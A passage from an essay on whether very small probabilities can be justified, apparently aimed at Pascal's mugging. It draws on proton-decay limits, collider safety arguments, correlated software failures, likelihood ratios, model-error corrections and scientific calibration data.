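Testing 10,000 copies at once cut the wait from 1.1 million years to 114. Physicists can test far more copies than that, because nature contains enormous numbers of identical ones.

Some theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons very rarely decay, but nobody has seen this happen. Super-Kamiokande, an underground detector in Japan, monitors tens of thousands of tonnes of pure water for the flash of light a decay would produce. By 2020 its physicists had analysed about 450,000 tonne-years of data (the mass of water multiplied by the observation time). A tonne of water contains about 3.3 × 10^29 protons, so this amounts to roughly 1.5 × 10^35 proton-years. The detector would detect about 40% of decays into a positron and a neutral pion, one of the most likely kinds, which leaves an effective 6 × 10^34 proton-years for that decay.

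The physicists found no such decay. They use 90% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 2.3, so the upper limit is about 4 × 10^-35 per proton per year. Their published result, an average lifetime of at least 2.4 × 10^34 years for this kind of decay, implies almost the same limit.

People collected this record in a little over two decades, and the limit is below 10^-30. So even a short-lived agent can support a very small upper limit by counting. Premise 3 has to be about the number of trials, and the age of the universe restricts that number much less than it first seems. But the physicists needed a theory to get this far. They treat watching a thousand protons for one year as equivalent to watching one proton for a thousand years because, according to physics, every proton has the same chance of decaying at every moment. We still can't distinguish 10^-35 from zero using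 this record.

Trials can also occur naturally. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole, or some other object, that would destroy the Earth. Physicists who reviewed its safety for CERN, the laboratory that runs it, responded by counting the cosmic rays that had already hit the Earth. A cosmic ray with an energy above 10^17 electronvolts hits the atmosphere with at least as much collision energy as the collider was designed to produce. More than 3 × 10^22 of these have struck the Earth since it formed, whereas the collider would produce about 10^17 collisions in its lifetime. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of at least 100,000 complete collider programmes on Earth.

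The rule of three, applied to this record, gives an upper limit of about 10^-22 per collision, or one in 100,000 for the whole programme. The physicists then extended the count to the other bodies in the visible universe, which gave about 10^31 programmes. If each counted as a clean trial, the limit would be about 3 × 10^-31 per programme. But astronomers have not watched every star. They know only that stars in general last a long time, which supports a less exact claim.

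The two kinds of collision also differ in how fast their products move. What a cosmic ray produces keeps moving at close to the speed of light and might pass through the Earth, while a collider could produce something slow enough to stay. Physicists addressed this difference by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast-moving debris and have survived for a very long time.

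### Records that only survivors can read

If a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to count it, so the Earth's share of the cosmic-ray record could not have included one. A record from a tank of water doesn't have this problem. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that the planet's survival therefore gives a false sense of security. Given that somebody is around to check, the probability of finding that the Earth has survived is 1, whether such catastrophes are common or rare. The likelihood ratio between any two values of p is therefore 1, and by Bayes' rule the posterior equals the prior. On this view, 3 × 10^22 clean trials provide no evidence about p.

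Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date at which the Earth formed. If catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this they derived an upper limit of one catastrophe per billion years, at 99.9% confidence.

Some people think survival does count as evidence. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and all of them miss. He could not have observed any other outcome, but it seems reasonable for him to conclude that they probably meant to miss. He can draw that conclusion only if he treats his survival as evidence instead of taking it as given. If he may do that, people on Earth may do the same with the survival of their planet, although philosophers still disagree about when the example carries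 over to a whole population of observers.

It is safest to use records that don't depend on the observer's survival. If a cosmic ray had destroyed the Moon or a distant white dwarf, people would probably still be around to notice. This doesn't work for every danger. Some physicists have speculated that a collision could set off a change in the vacuum that spreads at nearly the speed of light. We would get almost no warning before the change reached us, so seeing intact stars is weak evidence that it has never happened anywhere.

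### What would count as a trial of the mugger's claim?

"No such mugger has ever delivered" sounds like another clean record, and medical research has a useful check for such records. When a trial reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

The number of trials is smaller than it seems, because a promise that depends on payment is tested only when somebody pays, and a threat only when somebody refuses. Suppose all of the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived had paid a self-described Operator of the Seventh Dimension every day for 80 years and received nothing. Those trials, about 3 × 10^15 of them, would put an upper limit of 10^-15 on the probability that such a promise is kept. That is still too high to confirm the 10^-16 that Bostrom's Pascal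 began with. If a million people had each paid once, the limit would be three in a million.

A trial counts only to the extent that somebody would have noticed the event. Super-Kamiokande's physicists scale down their proton-years because the detector misses some decays. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, this is good evidence that burglary there is rare, provided they are telling the truth. Someone who had received a quadrillion happy days on Earth would presumably attract attention. But Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people in a simulation run from outside the Matrix, where the target can't see them. If he had carried out the threat a thousand times, the target's record would look exactly the same. The effective number of trials is therefore zero, and the rule of three gives no upper bound on the probability.

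It is also unclear which trials belong in the record, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. The mugger is a stranger who promises to come back with money, and some strangers like that do keep their word, so the record for this class includes some successes. He also belongs to the class of strangers who promise more than any human being could deliver. Presumably none of them has kept the promise, but the number of trials is modest. If the class is narrowed to people who claim to be Operators of the Seventh Dimension and name a figure of 10^18 happy days, he may be its only member. A narrower class fits the mugger better but contains fewer trials.

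Littlewood and Strigini met the same difficulty when they asked whether a company's past successes are evidence that its next program will be reliable. A larger sample of old programs is less likely to misrepresent the population it came from, but it doesn't help if the new program differs in some important way from everything in that population. They add that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Nobody has such a measure for muggers either, and a real Operator, if there were one, would differ from all the frauds in the respect that matters.

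The target could reply that there are probably no Operators at all, in which case every trial fails for the same reason. He would then be putting a large part of his prior on p being exactly zero, as in the variation on Laplace's rule. With half of his prior there and a million clean trials, his credence would be about 10^-12. The assumption seems much more reasonable for magic powers than for contrast agents. But whoever makes it has to defend it on grounds other than the record, such as whether magic powers are compatible with known physics.

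The record still gives a person good reason to expect nothing from the next stranger with a fantastic offer, and it would justify turning down any offer of ordinary size. But the upper limit it supports doesn't fall as the offer grows. The record contains no deliveries of 10^16 happy days and none of 3↑↑↑↑3, so the limit is 3/n for both. If the target thinks the larger promise is less likely to be kept, as Pascal did when the mugger went from 100 livres to 20,000, he must base that judgement on something other than the count.

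## Small probabilities that need no large sample

We can support a small probability by multiplying larger ones, as well as by counting. This is how we get the chance of 100 heads in a row, or the 10^-100 chance that a fair random-digit generator produces a particular string of 100 digits. If such figures are well founded, the argument has to replace premise 2's estimate of how much evidence a small probability requires.

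### Multiplying ordinary chances

Each digit has a 1/10 chance of matching the string. If no digit affects any other, all 100 match with probability

(1/10)^100 = 10^-100

The evidence for this figure is about single digits, which are easy to test. Suppose the string is 100 sevens. After 90,000 digits, the observed frequency of sevens will typically be within about 1% of the true chance. A 1% error in the chance of each digit changes the product by a factor of 1.01^100, or about 2.7, and a 2% error changes it by a factor of only about 7. So 90,000 observations can distinguish 10^-100 from 10^-99, which is the kind of precision premise 1 requires.

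The weak point is the assumption that no digit affects any other. Suppose each time someone switches the generator on, there is a one-in-a-million chance that it jams and repeats a single random digit. Every digit still turns up a tenth of the time overall. But the probability that the first 100 digits are all sevens is now about 10^-6 × 1/10 = 10^-7, so the product was too small by a factor of 10^93. The 90,000 digits would probably not have revealed the fault.

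This gives a defender of premise 2 a good reply. To show by testing alone that the generator jams less than once in 10^100 sessions, you would have to switch it on about 10^100 times. Multiplying probabilities reduces the number of observations needed only if there is some reason besides testing to believe the events are independent.

### When separately written programs fail together

Engineers have relied on the same kind of product in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting system takes the majority answer. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that each fail on one input in a million. The vote can go wrong only if at least two fail on the same input. There are three possible pairs, so if failures are independent, the probability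 of this is about 3 × 10^-12 per input, or about 10^-8 per hour at one input a second. If failures may be dependent, the same failure rates are compatible with anything from 0 to about 10^-2 per hour.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and the students were told not to discuss the project with each other. A program entered the experiment only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a 28th program. An earlier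 version of that program had already been through several million tests.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher.

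The product becomes less accurate as the number of factors grows. If the programs failed independently, the probability of eight failing on the same input would be below 10^-18, yet this happened twice in a million inputs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323 of those. If these two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

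Many of the joint failures came from shared mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result at limited precision. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, since the specification was clear on both matters.

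The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications, and that voting may still improve reliability, though by less than the product implies. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. According to Butler and Finelli, later experiments by other researchers confirmed the finding.

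Experiments like this can expose dependence only when joint failures are fairly common. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be around 10^-10 per hour. If the true rate were 10^-7, a century of testing would probably produce no joint failures. Engineers who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would believe the system was about a thousand times safer than it was.

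Knowledge of causes can support an assumption of independence where testing can't. Butler and Finelli think it reasonable to assume that computer hardware components fail independently if they have separate housings and power supplies, are electrically isolated, and are shielded well enough from their surroundings. Someone who understands coins has similar grounds for thinking that one flip doesn't influence the next. Programmers working in separate rooms are still prone to the same human errors, so separating them doesn't justify assuming that their errors are independent.

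The target of the mugging could try multiplying too. He could estimate the probability that Operators exist, that one of them would approach him, that this Operator would want a wallet, and that he would keep his word. He doesn't need to assume independence, because the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

holds for any two claims. Bostrom's Pascal implicitly uses it in going from 10^-15 for magic powers to 10^-16 for powers and kept promises, which means that he thinks an Operator would keep his promises one time in ten. But nobody has met an Operator, so that 1/10 is a guess. Thirty such guesses would give a probability of 10^-30. If each of them should have been 1/5, the right answer would be about 10^-21, a billion times higher.

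### Evidence that doubles the odds

An agent can also reach a very small credence by rejecting a hypothesis. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and she starts at even odds. Heads is twice as likely if the coin is two-headed, so every heads doubles the odds against its being fair. After 333 heads in a row, the odds are 2^333 to 1, and her credence that the coin is fair is below 10^-100. If every observation has a likelihood ratio of L, the number she needs to get from even odds to a small credence p is about

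log(1/p) / log L

The table compares this with the rule of three.

| Probability | Trials without the event, for a 95% upper limit | Doublings needed from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 3 × 10^6 | 20 |
| 10^-30 | 3 × 10^30 | 100 |
| 10^-100 | 3 × 10^100 | 333 |

The sample sizes differ so much because the two tasks use different kinds of evidence. To estimate how often a rare event happens, an agent needs enough trials to have a reasonable chance of seeing it. To reject a hypothesis, she can use common events, provided that the hypothesis makes them less likely than its rival does. Premise 2 is about right for estimating frequencies, but the mugging depends on a credence, and an agent can also get a credence from evidence against a hypothesis.

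The evidence from each flip can be weaker than a doubling of the odds. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and that this is true. Each heads multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.2 and each tails by 0.8. A typical run of 100 flips, with 60 heads and 40 tails, multiplies them by about 7.5. At that rate, it would take about 11,400 flips to push the credence that the coin is fair below 10^-100, which one person could do in a day or two.

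A single observation can also provide strong evidence. In *strong evidence is common*, Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. He puts the prior odds that a person is called Mark Xu at a generous one to a million, and guesses that his listener would afterwards have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence showed that name. The likelihood ratio from hearing those two words was therefore about 20 million, or roughly 24 doublings of the odds.

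But likelihood ratios, like chances, multiply only if the observations are independent, in this case under each hypothesis. Hearing Xu repeat his name 14 times doesn't provide 14 × 24 doublings, because an impostor would repeat it too. A commenter on Xu's post supposes that one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence. Then nobody can become more than 99.9% sure of Xu's identity by looking at licences, however many times they look. Evidence can usually make an improbable claim a serious possibility more easily than it can make the claim nearly certain.

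This is a serious problem for the mugging. To lower his credence from even odds to 10^-30 in this way, the target would need 100 independent observations that are each twice as likely if the mugger is lying. He could ask the mugger to make a lamp-post vanish. A refusal would count against the claim that the mugger is an Operator willing to prove it, but not against the claim that he is an Operator who reveals nothing until he has the wallet. That Operator would refuse as reliably as a liar, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of refusals would change the odds.

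### Is 53 prime?

Mathematics is a different kind of case, because a short argument seems to justify great confidence. *Infinite Certainty* denies that a person could be 99.99% confident that 53 is prime, on the grounds that anyone who tried to make 10,000 independent statements of that kind, using a new method for each, would be wrong more than once.

The essay alludes to an online chat from July 2006, which Peter de Blanc later posted under the same title, *Infinite Certainty*. One person agreed to pay the other $100 if 7 was not prime. He took the same bet on 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, declined it on 27, and went on accepting and declining correctly up to 49. After twelve correct bets, he accepted it on 51, which is 3 × 17.

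In *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% Certain That 53 Is Prime*, Chris Hallquist (2013) responds with a proof. If a number is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so the only candidates are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Since 53 is odd, it isn't divisible by 2, and since it doesn't end in 5 or 0, it isn't divisible by 5. The nearest multiples of 3 are 51 and 54, and the nearest multiples of 7 are 49 and 56, so none of the candidates divides 53 and it is prime.

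Hallquist accepts this standard of calibration, but denies that a person who is 99.99% confident of one statement must be able to produce 9,999 more. People get careless in long lists, and when Hallquist tried to write one himself, he soon typed "1 + 0 = 10". The man who lost $100 probably hadn't checked 51 as carefully as Hallquist checked 53, so his mistake is weak evidence about a claim that somebody has checked properly.

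Hallquist seems right about this. The 10,000 statements were supposed to measure how reliable a person is about 53, but working through such a long list changes how reliable the person is. Someone could also become more confident with less work by doing the four divisions, looking 53 up in a printed table and running a short program. If each method had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly confirming that 53 is prime, and these errors were independent, the chance that all three did so would be 10^-9. As with the missile programs, a shared source of error could make the real chance much higher. For example, a person who had misunderstood the word "prime" might misread all three results. Still, 99.99% is a modest target that doesn't take 10,000 tests to reach.

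### Too many possibilities for a minimum credence

Some credences can be tiny without any evidence to lower them. A lottery that draws one number from 000000 to 999999 has a million possible results. If an agent gave every result a credence of at least 10^-5, her credences would add up to at least 10, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive results can't add up to more than 1.

In general, if n mutually exclusive possibilities each have a credence of at least f, their credences add up to at least nf, which exceeds 1 when n is greater than 1/f. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* has a smaller example of the same conflict, in which no assignment of probabilities can satisfy minimums of 0.73 and 0.28, because they add up to 1.01.

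This rules out a minimum credence for every claim, even a minimum as low as 10^-120, the reciprocal of the largest number of trials the visible universe could have performed. One person can flip a coin 399 times in an afternoon, and those flips have more than 10^120 possible sequences of results. Before the first flip, the person must give at least one of those sequences a credence below 10^-120.

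In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky uses this point against the mugger. The mugger asks whether his target could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. The target admits he couldn't, but says his fallibility can't raise the probability of arbitrary statements, because his credences would then add up to more than 1. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* treats lotteries and elections differently for a related reason. A forecaster who gives a candidate 999,999,999 chances in a billion needs strong information to move that far from 50%, and any weakness in that information should move her estimate back towards 50%. A ticket in a billion-ticket lottery starts at one in a billion, so the same doubt doesn't raise its chance of winning.

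But additivity shows only that some claims must have tiny credences, and the mugger's may not be among them. Symmetry settles how to divide the total among lottery tickets, since there is no reason to favour one number over another, but the mugger's possible promises have no such symmetry. Suppose a target considers only promises of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on happy days, and gives a probability of 0.6/k² to receiving exactly 2^k days. These probabilities add up to about 0.99, so they are coherent. Yet at k = 100 the promise is about 10^30 days and its probability is 6 × 10^-5, which is far more than enough to make paying the better choice. Coherence requires the probabilities to approach zero as the promises grow, but doesn't require them to fall as fast as c/N.

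A tiny credence of this kind doesn't prevent an agent from learning. Hallquist discusses an argument by the Christian apologist William Lane Craig, who points out that an ordinary report convinces people that last night's lottery numbers were 4, 2, 9, 7, 8 and 3, although that result was extremely improbable. Craig therefore rejects the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Hallquist answers that a miracle has a prior probability far below one in a million, and that most Christians would want much more evidence for Joseph Smith's golden plates than for a lottery result.

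A comment on Hallquist's post identifies another difference, the probability of a false report. Suppose lottery announcements are correct only 90% of the time. If 429783 is the winning number, the probability of hearing it announced is 0.9. If another number won, there is a 10% chance of a false announcement, but it could name any of about a million numbers, so the probability of hearing 429783 is about 10^-7. The likelihood ratio is 9 million, which raises the credence that 429783 won from one in a million to 90%.

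The likelihood ratio is much smaller when a false report is likely to name that particular result. Another comment gives the example of checking the lottery online at the house of a friend who knows your number and has used his wi-fi to prank guests. If he would fake a win for one visitor in 1,000, seeing your number on the screen has a likelihood ratio of only about 1,000, and the probability that you have won is still about one in 1,000. The mugger is similar to the friend, since a liar who wants a wallet has an obvious reason to promise something enormous. His promise is therefore very weak evidence that he can keep it.

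### How far finite evidence can move a credence

Since one lottery announcement can multiply the odds by 9 million, the number of observations doesn't by itself limit how small a credence evidence can support. The strength of each observation matters as well. Suppose each of M observations can change the odds by a factor of at most L. Together they can change the odds by at most L^M, so an agent who starts at even odds can't reach a credence much below L^-M. If every one of 10^120 observations doubled the odds, the smallest credence she could reach would be about

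2^-(10^120) ≈ 10^-(3 × 10^119)

This is vastly smaller than the limit of 3 × 10^-120 from counting the same number of trials, but still far above 1/(3↑↑↑3). In about 12 trillion observations, doublings can reach the reciprocal of a tower of four threes, which counting could not. But they can't reach the reciprocal of a tower of five threes, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. Stronger observations hardly help, because even if each one multiplied the odds by a trillion, the exponent would be only about 40 times larger.

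So a weaker version of premise 2 survives, in which getting from even odds to p takes at least log(1/p)/log L observations. This is no obstacle for ordinary large stakes. Pascal can get from even odds to the 10^-18 he needs to refuse his mugger's final offer by halving the odds only 60 times, if he can find suitable evidence. But for Yudkowsky's original stakes, no amount of evidence available in this universe could make his probability low enough unless his prior was already almost that low.

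This limit depends on there being some maximum likelihood ratio L, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply one. Imagine an instrument whose readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on either 0 or 1. A reading of x favours the second hypothesis by a factor of

e^(x − 1/2)

The likelihood ratio has no upper limit as x grows. A single reading of 231 would favour the second hypothesis by more than 10^100 to 1. If something is impossible under a hypothesis, seeing it once refutes the hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio is infinite.

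In practice, anyone who saw a reading of 231 would conclude that the instrument was broken. The possibility of error keeps real likelihood ratios finite. If a fault could produce a given reading with probability ε whichever hypothesis is true, that reading can be at most 1/ε times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. An instrument with an error rate of one in a trillion can therefore provide a likelihood ratio of at most about a trillion per reading.

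*Pascal's Muggle* applies this reasoning to a human life. Yudkowsky supposes that a person takes in a million bits a second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. He says the total likelihood ratio of this evidence is at most 10^(10^26), which he means as an absurdly generous ceiling. His assumptions give a limit of only about 10^(4 × 10^16), since the person receives about 3 × 10^15 bits, each worth at most a factor of 10^12.

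The mugger in Yudkowsky's dialogue uses the ceiling to argue that his target should pay. He asks the target to imagine that the sky has split open and that he now takes the offer seriously. No evidence could have raised the target's credence by more than a factor of 10^(10^26), so the mugger argues that it must already be at least about 10^-(10^26). A credence that large, multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, is more than enough to justify paying. The target still refuses. He says that if he really saw the sky open, he would decide that his original prior had been a mistake and start again, but that he doesn't have to do this merely because somebody asks him to imagine it. He concedes that this makes his credences incoherent, but says this is acceptable for someone who can't work out everything his beliefs imply.

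## How the chance of a mistaken model limits extreme confidence

A calculation of a tiny probability may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine someone reading a scientific report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader shouldn't simply adopt that figure, because it depends on the report's argument being sound. Among a billion arguments that look equally convincing, many probably have hidden flaws.

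Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X given A), so the reader has to estimate the other probabilities. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

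The effect is larger for smaller numbers. Suppose the calculated probability is 10^-20, the chance of a flaw is 10^-3, and the probability of the event if there is a flaw is 10^-6. Then

P(X) ≈ 10^-20 + 10^-6 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-9

Almost all of this comes from the second term, so a calculated probability of 10^-40 would have given the same answer. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk on collider safety. If his argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the overall probability could be that low only if the probability of a disaster given a flawed argument were below 10^-37.

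Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper might be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and readers should have taken the report's 10^-9 at face value. The weighted average of the report's answer and the paper's 10^-6 is 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, which is still about 10^-7.

### How often careful work goes wrong

An argument about risk can fail because the background theory is wrong, because someone misapplied a good theory, or because of an arithmetic error. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. Nobody at the time knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15.

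Ord and colleagues used several error rates to estimate how common such failures are. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the articles in a large biomedical database, and a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the times they give a drug. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, and audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of around 88%. Ord and colleagues conclude that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

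These rates are only a rough guide. Most of the errors in the journal sample came from rounding or copying, and a rounding error rarely overturns a finding that an experiment is safe. Readers of a risk report need to know how often an argument contains an error that would change its conclusion, and nobody has good statistics on that.

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which began running in the United States in 2000, might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. In a safety paper, a team of physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year. If each step had even a 10^-4 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

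The safety case did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be left to observe the Earth's destruction. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. But their corrected limit was less than 10^-12 per year, lower than the original. This supports Ord and colleagues' view that experts overlook flaws in important arguments, though it also shows that finding a flaw need not raise the estimated risk.

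A second argument for the same conclusion can justify more confidence if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons why the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth with a black hole. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays create, so it would already have been in danger. And if they could lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, all three would fail with probability 10^-9.

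If ten independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail would be 10^-30. But it is hard to think of ten independent reasons for anything. Physicists who share a theory can share its mistakes, just as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared gaps in their knowledge of geometry.

### 9,410 correct guesses out of 37,100

The same problem arises when the tiny probability comes from an experiment. The physicist E. T. Jaynes works through a case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003). Two researchers reported that Gloria Stewart had tried to guess a card by telepathy 37,100 times. Each guess had a 20% chance of being right by luck, so the expected number of correct guesses was 7,420, with a standard deviation of about 77. She made 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations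 above that.

Her success rate was 25.36%. The hypothesis that she really could guess at that rate makes the data more probable than pure luck does by a factor of

(0.2536/0.2)^9410 × (0.7464/0.8)^27690 ≈ 10^136

Jaynes put his prior for extrasensory perception at about 10^-10. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, Mrs Stewart's results should have made even someone with a prior of 10^-100 almost certain that she was telepathic.

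Jaynes was not persuaded, because such a report could have come about in other ways. Somebody might have recorded the guesses wrongly or left out her bad days, she might have used a hidden mirror, or the researchers might have invented the whole thing. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even the innocent ones. Deception could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, so the score isn't evidence for one over the other.

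Suppose, for illustration, that deception has a prior of 10^-3. It is then 10^7 times as probable as telepathy both before and after the experiment. The experiment all but rules out luck, which leaves deception almost certain and telepathy at about 10^-7. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10^136 has therefore made telepathy only a thousand times more probable. Another million guesses at the same rate would hardly change this, because the probability of luck is already negligible.

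In this example, finite evidence seems to have produced an extremely small credence, about 10^-133, in the hypothesis that Mrs Stewart was only guessing and that the report is accurate. If she was only guessing and somebody falsified the scores, that counts as deception, which is now the most probable hypothesis. The tiny credence applies to the two claims together, so we can't infer from it how confident to be about whether she had any unusual ability.

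A small chance of a shared fault can also make agreement less convincing as more witnesses agree. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) consider witnesses trying to identify a criminal in a police line-up. In a fair line-up, each witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. In a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out, each witness picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Suppose 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

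If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability that he is guilty is about 94%, the highest that unanimous witnesses can produce. With ten, it drops to about 59%, because honest witnesses are wrong often enough that ten of them are unlikely to agree, so the line-up was probably biased. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three.

The target of the mugging could ask a hundred friends whether the stranger is lying, and they would presumably all say yes. They would also say yes if they shared a view about what exists outside the visible universe and that view were mistaken. Their agreement is therefore no evidence for that view, although it is good evidence that the stranger is lying if the view is right.

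Evidence for a surprising claim has more effect when people can test the claim and rule out more ordinary explanations, which Pascal's mugger gives them no way to do. Jaynes describes how he and a colleague found a way to analyse signals that was orders of magnitude better than the usual one. Other scientists didn't believe them at first. They gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, and it eventually won acceptance.

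### A million judgements at one in a million

Calibration measures the risk of error from every source. A person whose one-in-a-million credences are well calibrated is wrong only about once in a million such judgements, even counting the errors that come from misreading the question or relying on a bad theory.

It is hard to show that anyone meets this standard. *Infinite Certainty* calculates that a person who made one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day would need about a year to make a million. At that pace, a trillion would take about 950,000 years, not the hundred lifetimes given in the essay. A person who kept up the pace for eighty years would make 84 million statements. If none were wrong, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 4 × 10^-8 on the person's error rate.

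Nobody could check that many statements or think much about each one. Even an ambitious pace of ten careful judgements a day for fifty years gives only 182,500. If all of them were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be about one in 60,000. A lifetime of good judgement is therefore not enough to show that a person's one-in-a-million credences are right, let alone credences of 10^-30.

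Short tests show much less. In *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, a LessWrong commenter says he got two out of ten questions wrong when he was 96% confident of each answer. He took this as a sign of overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated person would do at least that badly about 6% of the time. He also points out that a short test could easily miss the rare question that someone gets wrong after claiming a one-in-a-million chance of error.

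Grouping similar judgements might help us check extreme confidence. Someone who predicts that each ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose makes a million judgements, and a single draw shows that exactly one is wrong. He is therefore perfectly calibrated at one in a million. But his accuracy comes from the rules of the lottery, so it is no evidence of how well he can recognise a liar.

Other groups contain far fewer independent judgements than they appear to. A person who thinks magic powers are impossible can reject a million different stories about them, but her rejections count for little more than one judgement because they all depend on her view of magic. She is right about every story if that view is correct, but a mistake in it could make her wrong about thousands of them at once.

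Pooling the records of many people creates a different problem, since the overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on hard questions. Suppose a group makes 999,000 easy judgements without a mistake and 1,000 hard ones with one mistake. Its overall error rate is one in a million, but its error rate on the hard questions is one in a thousand. The mugger's claim looks easy to reject, but the target needs to know whether it is easy enough for the error rate to be as low as 10^-30.

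*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) provides some evidence on whether good calibration at ordinary levels carries over to extreme ones. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and studies in which many laboratories measured the same thing. Scientists report an uncertainty with each measurement, which implies how often two measurements of the same quantity should disagree by a given amount. Bailey compared this with how often they actually did. The table gives the results for particle physics and the multi-laboratory studies. The expected values are for errors that follow a bell curve.

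| Disagreement, in standard uncertainties | Expected | Particle physics | Laboratory comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 32% | 41% | 58% |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 16% | 35% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 7.5% | 23% |
| More than 5 | 5.7 × 10^-7 | 2.4% | 12% |
| More than 10 | 1.5 × 10^-23 | 0.4% | 4.2% |

The particle physicists did fairly well at the first level, where disagreements were about 1.3 times as common as expected. Disagreements were about 42,000 times as common as expected at five standard uncertainties, and more than 10^20 times as common at ten. A physicist whose ordinary error bars were nearly right could therefore have underestimated the probability of extreme disagreements by twenty orders of magnitude.

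Bailey thinks large disagreements usually come from effects that nobody had considered. For example, physicists at the Large Electron-Positron collider in Geneva took five years to discover that electric trains were disturbing their measurements of a particle's mass. Current from the railway was leaking through the ground into the collider's vacuum pipe. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but doesn't remove this kind of error. An agent with unlimited time could therefore still be badly wrong about a small probability if she kept observing in the same way.

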